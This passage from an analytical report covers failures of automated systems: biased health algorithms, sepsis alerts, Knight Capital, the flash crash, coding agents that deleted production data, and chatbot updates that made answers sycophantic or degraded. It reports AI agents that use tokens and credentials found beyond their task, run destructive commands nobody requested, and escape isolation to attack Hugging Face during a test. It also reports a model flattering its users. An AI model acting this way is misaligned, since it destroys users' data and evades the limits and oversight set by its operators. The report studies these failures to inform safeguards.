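Within days of publication, New York's regulators told Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that made the software, to stop using it or provide evidence against the findings (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). UnitedHealth defended the product (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The 84% reduction comes from the joint experiment, not from a later version in use.

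### What reversed appeals show about nH Predict

Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with patients' later health, but people outside an insurance company usually can't. A dispute over another UnitedHealth product, nH Predict, shows how little they can conclude without that comparison. The product estimates how much care a patient needs after an illness or injury. It compares the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million patients and gives a target discharge date, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

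In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. The patients had been covered by Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people. The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the insurer overrode doctors using a model it knew to have "a 90% error rate". According to Healthcare Dive, this figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

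At these rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800, so the appeals alone are compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. How much more likely they would have to be depends on the true error rate. The odds that an appealed denial is wrong equal the odds for all denials, multiplied by how many times likelier wrongly denied patients are to appeal. A 90% reversal rate means odds of 9 to 1, so:

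| True share of denials that are wrong | How many times likelier wrongly denied patients must be to appeal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 (equally likely) |
| 50% | 9 |
| 30% | 21 |
| 10% | 81 |

The reversals are still a reason for concern. For the true rate of wrongful denials to be as low as 10%, people who were wrongly denied would have to appeal at 81 times the rate of people who were correctly denied. A true rate of 50%, which is far below 90%, wouldn't require such an extreme difference in appeal rates.

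The figure has other problems as a measure of the model's error rate. An insurer may reverse a denial because the patient's doctor has sent new documents, even if the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. The figure also leaves out every patient whose care the insurer approved. Staff took part in the decisions too, so the figure doesn't distinguish their mistakes from the model's. The 0.2% may not describe these patients, because Healthcare Dive cites the same number from a general analysis of denials in 2021 by KFF, a health policy organisation.

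Having independent doctors review a random sample of denials would give a much better estimate of the error rate. With 400 cases, the estimate could be accurate to within about five percentage points.

UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide", and it argued that the case should be dismissed because the patients hadn't completed their appeals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. The judge let part of the case continue. Two claims remained, both about whether UnitedHealth had kept its contract with members, according to a letter to the court from the insurer's lawyer (Pappas, 2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) then opposed the plaintiffs' demands for internal records. In March 2026 a judge ordered the insurer to disclose records showing whether the technology was designed to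 override doctors' judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

The case against UnitedHealth may end without anyone establishing the model's error rate. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plaintiffs got access to records because plan documents had promised that clinicians would make the decisions. Whether UnitedHealth kept that promise does not depend on how accurate the model was. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over which defences the insurer could raise (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

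### Human review as a safeguard

Epic's alerts, Optum's scores and nH Predict's discharge dates all went to people who could disagree with them. Such review protects patients only if reviewers see the cases the system gets wrong, have time to consider them and are free to decide differently.

Reviewers often don't see the errors. Alerts draw attention to patients with high scores, so the sepsis model prompted no review of the 1,709 patients it missed at Michigan. Clinicians could still find these patients in the usual way, but without help from the software.

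Too many false alarms can make people stop responding. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where an earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For its replacement, the developers chose a cut-off to limit false alarms and accepted a sensitivity of 76% instead of their target of 80%. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that about 60% of alerts should be correct. In Dutta and colleagues' test, even Epic's new version stayed below 50% at every cut-off. Kamran and colleagues also cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the original model.

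Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. They suggest having a nurse check each alert before it reaches a doctor, which would save doctors time but add to the nurse's work.

Reviewers can also follow a system too closely. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could look at a patient's records before deciding on enrolment. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little, if any, of the bias. This doesn't prove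 that they trusted the score too much, since enrolment also depended on factors such as where a patient's doctor worked. Each doctor also saw only their own patients, and the bias was visible only when thousands of patients were compared.

Employers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. According to InsuranceNewsNet, the news organisation STAT reported that managers at UnitedHealth had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. If that is right, a reviewer who approved 22 days instead of a projected 20 would have missed the goal, because the stay would be 10% longer than projected.

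When clinicians follow alerts, they can make a system look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. A false alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and if the patient also had failing organs for some other reason, the record would show a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates at their four sites didn't change after the new alerts began, which suggests the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

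### Why outside tests find more, and why they come late

An outside team can question how a model's developers defined success. Epic's and Optum's developers could have tested their models on millions more patients without finding these faults, because each extra patient would have had the same kind of label. The Michigan researchers changed the definition of sepsis and the time at which a prediction counted. Obermeyer and colleagues used illnesses and laboratory results instead of costs. Outsiders also test a model on different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's accuracy varied across nine hospitals.

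These tests appeared years after the models were released. The first sepsis model came out in 2018 and the Michigan study in June 2021. The four-site study of the second model appeared more than three years after that model's release.

The time needed to collect enough cases explains little of the delay at a large hospital. Researchers need about 370 cases of sepsis to measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points. The University of Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months of the 2026 study, so it would need about five weeks. Two small hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months, so they would need about 20 months even if they combined their data.

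Access is a bigger obstacle because companies usually keep such models private. Outsiders can't run a model until a hospital has bought and installed it, and the hospital must then be willing to share records and publish the result. Obermeyer and colleagues call their access to a commercial system's inputs, outputs and outcomes a rare opportunity. Publication adds more time. The last patients in Wong and colleagues' study were from March 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026.

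Hospitals can test a model themselves instead of waiting for a published study. Mass General Brigham ran the new sepsis model silently for almost six months before considering whether to use it, so no patient's care depended on it during the test. Silent testing is harder once staff rely on a system. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study would have preferred to test both versions silently, but they couldn't switch off the alerts because staff were using them to care for patients.

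## Case reports of fast failures in trading software and AI agents

The faults in hospital software stayed hidden for years because nothing looked wrong. Other failures are obvious almost at once but do their damage before anyone can respond. In 2012 a trading firm lost about $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trades, and in 2026 an AI agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds. Case reports help explain how such failures unfold and what could have limited them, but they can't show how often the failures happen, because people rarely write reports about agents that work properly.

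### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, SMARS, flooded the market with orders that no customer had placed. SMARS was ordinary programmed software, not a trained model, so the case shows the effect of speed without the effect of learning.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the sequence in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Until 2003, Knight sometimes did this with a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight then stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight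 moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on August 1. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The company installed the new code in stages, starting on July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. Installing in stages probably couldn't have revealed the mistake, because orders with the flag wouldn't arrive until the programme opened.

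The first warnings came an hour and a half before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up having unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

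Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes was time to stop rather than detection delay in the formula for errors before correction. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't show the limit for each account and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

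In one attempted fix, staff removed the new code, a natural suspect, from the seven servers where it was working. The older version contained the fault, so this rollback made things worse by letting more customer orders start Power Peg.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up, but nothing enforced it automatically. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off at the limit would have stopped the router within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

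The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. That is easier to see afterwards, when everyone knows which server to check. A cut-off is a better safeguard against unknown faults because it works whatever the cause. Knight had missed a chance to add one after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote real prices. Knight changed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

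Investigators traced Knight's loss to a counter that somebody had moved seven years earlier. They might not be able to trace a trained model's failure to its cause, but an automatic cut-off would stop the model's orders as well as it would stop those of software like Knight's.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Two years before Knight's loss, many firms' trading programs together disrupted the whole US market, although most of the programs probably did what their owners intended. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes. The index then regained most of the loss.

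Twelve days after the crash, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, issued their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The final findings followed on September 30, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The final report focused on an investment firm that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect its shares against a fall in the market. E-mini contracts are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

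Tying sales to volume can create a feedback loop. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but fast traders who buy contracts and resell them seconds later also add to the volume. Suppose 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 80,000, the algorithm sells 7,200, although no lasting buyer has appeared. The regulators found something like this in the trading records, where high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second period but added only about 200 to their holdings.

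The fall then spread. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the report, describes how arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between related markets, moved to other markets and caused widespread disruption within minutes.

People disagreed about how much the one large sale was to blame for the crash. WatersTechnology took the report to mean that the sale had triggered it, but Chilton concluded from the report that there was "no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day and buyers were already scarce. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the sale as a normal hedge and pointed out that more than half of it took place while prices were rising again. The regulators' figures support CME's point about timing, because the algorithm had sold only about 35,000 of the 75,000 contracts when the price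 stopped falling.

In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year. But he had used the same tactic on many other days without a crash, so the tactic alone can't explain it. The economists Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined the E-mini records and found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed how they traded when prices fell.

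The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If one badly designed order caused the crash, limits on individual firms might prevent another crash. If ordinary programs can cause a crash by reacting to one another, as in the tightly coupled systems that Perrow described, the market also needs a way to interrupt all of them.

### Whether trading halts and order limits work

The crash provided some evidence that trading halts help. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price started to recover soon after trading resumed. The price might have recovered anyway, since one case can't show what would have happened without the pause. But five seconds is too short for people to confer, so if the pause helped, it was probably by breaking the feedback loop between programs. Individual shares had no such safeguard, and a few briefly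 traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing these with Limit Up–Limit Down, which also blocks trades outside a moving range of prices. The results have been mixed. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded products on August 24, 2015. Critics argued that so many separate halts made it harder to work out what funds holding those shares were worth.

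The prospect of a trading halt can also make investors sell sooner. China introduced market-wide halts on January 4, 2016, and they ended trading early that day and again on January 7. The regulator then suspended the halts and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as prices approach the level that would trigger a halt.

Order limits act earlier, before a faulty order reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that they complied, but they hadn't considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

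Knight's loss is a warning about letting companies judge their own safeguards. Its reviewers mostly listed the controls it already had and confirmed that they worked, so they missed that it had no automatic limit that could stop its router. Because Knight had no such limit, its loss is poor evidence against order limits.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

Programmers had written every step that Knight's router could take, but an AI agent chooses its own steps and may choose a destructive one that nobody requested. This happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage bookings. The AI Incident Database gives the date as April 24, 2026.

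Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some news coverage wrongly said that Anthropic operates Cursor.

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to solve it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. This required a token, a key that authorises commands, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume contained the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers depended on.

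The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings made since then from payments, calendars and emails.

The model erred by deleting the volume as a repair without being asked and without checking the volume's contents. When Crane asked why, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The rule was worded for commands in Git, a tool that stores earlier versions of code, but its purpose clearly applied to a database too. Crane calls the answer a confession, but it is weaker evidence than that word implies, because the model wrote it after the event and it may not match the computation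 that led to the command.

That error did so much damage because of how PocketOS and Railway had set up access, deletion and backups. Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a company blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, which disagrees with Crane on some points:

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | PocketOS created the token to manage web addresses. Like every Railway token, it could do anything. | Railway offered narrower tokens, but its interface made it easy to create one with full access. |
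| Confirmation | Railway deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. | This is correct. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on the website, but not one made by a direct command. |
| Backups | Railway kept backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it. | Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere. The deletion made backups look unavailable. |

Both sides had an interest in their version, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its services for AI agents. Railway's account of the backups fits the outcome better, because Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware both report that the database was recovered. Crane couldn't have known this when he wrote, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. His first post alone would lead readers to believe that PocketOS had permanently lost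 three months of data.

Railway now also delays deletions made by direct command for 48 hours. This loosens the coupling, much as a seven-day hold would for the benefits agency. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the mistake.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by sending a command directly, and a fixed set of tools can't prevent this if the agent can also find a powerful token.

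### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account of the report in Russian.

The developer had asked the agent to update a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 folder links, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted the files there. Its log listed 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

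Here the model made a kind of programming mistake that people also make. Once running, the script was ordinary code, like Knight's router, and it deleted about 540 files a second. The agent immediately and honestly reported the problem, telling the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent not to change the live files, and the agent had completed ten earlier tasks without trouble. Ten successes give little assurance, because even if all the tasks were equally risky, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

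The script reached the live files despite the instruction to leave them alone. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files a command can touch, but Antipov notes that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an additional Linux system. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, which was on the same disk, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. InternetUA adds that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents.

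All the numbers come from the developer. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* mentions that the original post has since disappeared from Reddit. The explanation is technically plausible, but nobody outside the project has verified the count.

### Other agent failures, real and mistaken

Several people reported similar losses in July 2026 after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three cases. One developer recovered his deleted files from backups. Another said the model had cleared a live database by running destructive tests on it. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac and acknowledged that he had given the agent full access to it.

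OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" of its Codex coding agent deleting users' home folders, said Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model typically tried to define a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting programs use to find the folder that holds a user's personal files, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened most often when users had turned on full access and were running the agent without a sandbox or automatic review.

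Copies of one model made the same mistake on different people's computers, so the pattern is a failure mode in the sense used for the X-ray reader Model A. Models from different companies may share it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported in August that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a home folder for a temporary backup, which is close to the mistake Sottiaux described. Two companies' models are too few to establish a trend.

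OpenAI had seen related behaviour in tests before release, though not necessarily the mistake with home folders. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) describes examples from the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI reports its tests. In one, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7. In the system card, OpenAI predicted that destructive actions would be rare but acknowledged that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did.

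Some reports attribute failures to the wrong program. In March 2026 a user claimed that Claude Code was erasing unsaved changes to a project every ten minutes. *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated the claim as fact and advised readers on how to prevent the problem. The user then discovered that the cause was a tool they had built and left running on the same computer.

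Even accurate reports are a selected sample. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than about a deletion they reversed in five minutes, and some companies may keep their losses private. The posts also don't include the number of tasks that agents completed safely, so readers can't use them to calculate a failure rate.

The largest known failure involving many agents began in an evaluation, not in use by customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR had to use AI agents,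 which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the evidence, so its findings may contain errors.

### Permissions, confirmation steps and backups

In the two best-described deletions, the same safeguards would have had different effects:

| Safeguard | PocketOS | The 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A token limited to web addresses couldn't have deleted the volume. | An agent able to change only the mirror couldn't have deleted live files. |
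| Approval by a person | Crane would probably have refused a request to delete a volume. | The developer might have agreed to delete the old mirror without noticing the links. |
| Limit on the number of deletions | One command deleted everything, so a limit would not have helped. | A limit of 10,000 files would have stopped the script after about 19 seconds and saved at least 38,000 live files. |
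| Recent backup kept elsewhere | PocketOS could have restored its data without waiting for Railway. | The developer could have restored most of the files. |

Approval depends on a person recognising the danger in time. A developer who must approve hundreds of harmless commands may start accepting them without checking them, much as clinicians stopped responding to false sepsis alarms. Crane wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. These would be less tiring if Railway and similar companies used them only for irreversible actions.

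Backups work even if nobody foresaw the failure, as long as the agent can't delete them too. However, they restore only data. PocketOS eventually got its database back, but a backup can't undo the disruption to a rental business that Saturday, and it would not have reversed any of Knight's trades.

Narrow permissions prevent the damage in the first place, and they don't require anyone to understand why the model made its mistake. But they also limit what the agent can do without help, which is probably why some users turn on full access. The limits have to cover everything the agent can access. The PocketOS agent searched for a token when it needed one, and in another example from OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for login credentials and used them without permission. If PocketOS had limited the token for web addresses but left a more powerful one in another file, the agent might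 have found that one instead.

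## Case reports of chatbot updates that reached millions of users

A chatbot that starts giving worse answers still appears to work, so the failure is harder to notice than a deleted database. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a change that made a chatbot's answers worse and later explained what had gone wrong. One company reacted within a day, while another took about three weeks to start investigating. Their explanations are useful evidence about the causes but much weaker evidence about the harm.

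### How an update made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it reached all users the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Users soon complained of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged more serious effects, saying the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger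 and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, about three days after the release began, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation, as a stopgap to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

During post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score the model's answers. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

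An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is the weighted average of the two scores:

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

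If two changes each raise the weight on ratings by ten percentage points, training still favours the honest answer with either change alone, but favours flattery with both. A developer who tested each change separately would approve both.

OpenAI didn't publish the real weights or a test of the model with each change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. They plausibly mattered, because thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The researcher John Schulman, quoted in the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes a prompt and rates the answer.

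### Why every check passed the update

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Passed | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the new version | People often like flattery |
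| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |

The user trial was an A/B test, in which some users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI tested several candidates this way. Users preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing the winner by these measures favours the candidate that flatters most.

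A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose 55% of users prefer the new version. With 400 users, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the result might be due to chance. With 40,000 users, the margin is half a point, and the company can be very confident that users prefer the new version, even though it shouldn't release it. The arithmetic of staged releases assumes that someone will recognise a failure. This failure was common enough to appear in a small trial, but it registered as success on OpenAI's measures.

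OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for it in 2022. Adler, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should have had such tests, but he also asks what they would have shown. A bad score would have stopped the release only if OpenAI had been willing to act on it.

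Accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned OpenAI. The company writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review, but OpenAI's makes its decision look more reasonable.

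Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the tests and trial over its expert testers. He may be right, but a vague doubt is a weak reason to stop an update if testers find something slightly wrong with most updates and most turn out well. OpenAI didn't publish how often its testers had raised doubts about earlier updates.

### Whether OpenAI's changes worked

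OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases if the model behaved badly, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to run early trials with volunteers and publish more detailed notes on small updates.

The rollback was only a partial fix. It restored a version from late March, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of those updates, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

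In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests used a similar score, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

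Independent evidence also supports an improvement, though a less complete one. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play the user in 20-turn conversations about conspiracy theories, pseudoscience and delusions, and two research assistants graded every reply. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by severity. But GPT-5 remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back. The two graders agreed only moderately, and the study had just 14 conversations for each model and interface.

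Kirgis and colleagues also tested the models through the API, the connection that software developers and most researchers use. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as often through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI offered that API version for evaluating the chat model. When they tested one API model again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. An outside test may therefore not reflect the product that people use, and its results may soon be out of date.

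OpenAI released its April 2025 update with little explanation, but it has published more about later updates. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental distress by 65–80%. With an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI published tests of mental health conversations and, for the first time, of behaviour with under-18s.

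Improvements don't necessarily last. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy. The average score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 in the second generation, then fell to 1.48 in the third. The overall increase was small but too large to be due to chance.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models that defer less to users also tend to be less likely to change their answers when users give them good evidence. A developer who measures only how often a model defers to users might therefore make it resist valid corrections, so a launch test should include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

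OpenAI still has a commercial reason to please users. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Three bugs that degraded Claude's answers

Users complained about Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the ordinary software that runs the models.

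The earliest fault began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests until August 29, when a routine change to how requests were distributed among servers misdirected many more. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.

A faulty setting introduced on August 25 sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer to an English question could contain Thai characters. Another change that week exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. The fault sometimes made Claude discard the most likely next token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

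The first bug initially sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong server, but over its whole course about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request go there. If each request had been independent, even a 0.8% rate would have given someone who sent 45 requests a 30% chance of this. But follow-up requests usually went to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

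Anthropic's tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small effects are also hard to measure. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, but only 40% when a bug affects them. If the bug affects 0.8% of questions, accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the 0.4 points that chance alone typically moves the score on a test of 10,000 questions. If the bug affects 16% of questions, accuracy falls by 6.4 points. That drop is easy to see, but only if the test runs on the affected servers at the right time. Anthropic has since promised to test its live systems continuously.

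Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug began. Privacy rules slowed the search by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The company corrected the routing on September 4, and the fix had reached all its own services by September 16. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public status log, shows the incident closed on September 17. Engineers could fix the code without retraining any model. They also undid for Sonnet 4 the change that had exposed the compiler fault, although they had never managed to reproduce the fault on that model.

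### Grok's 16 hours

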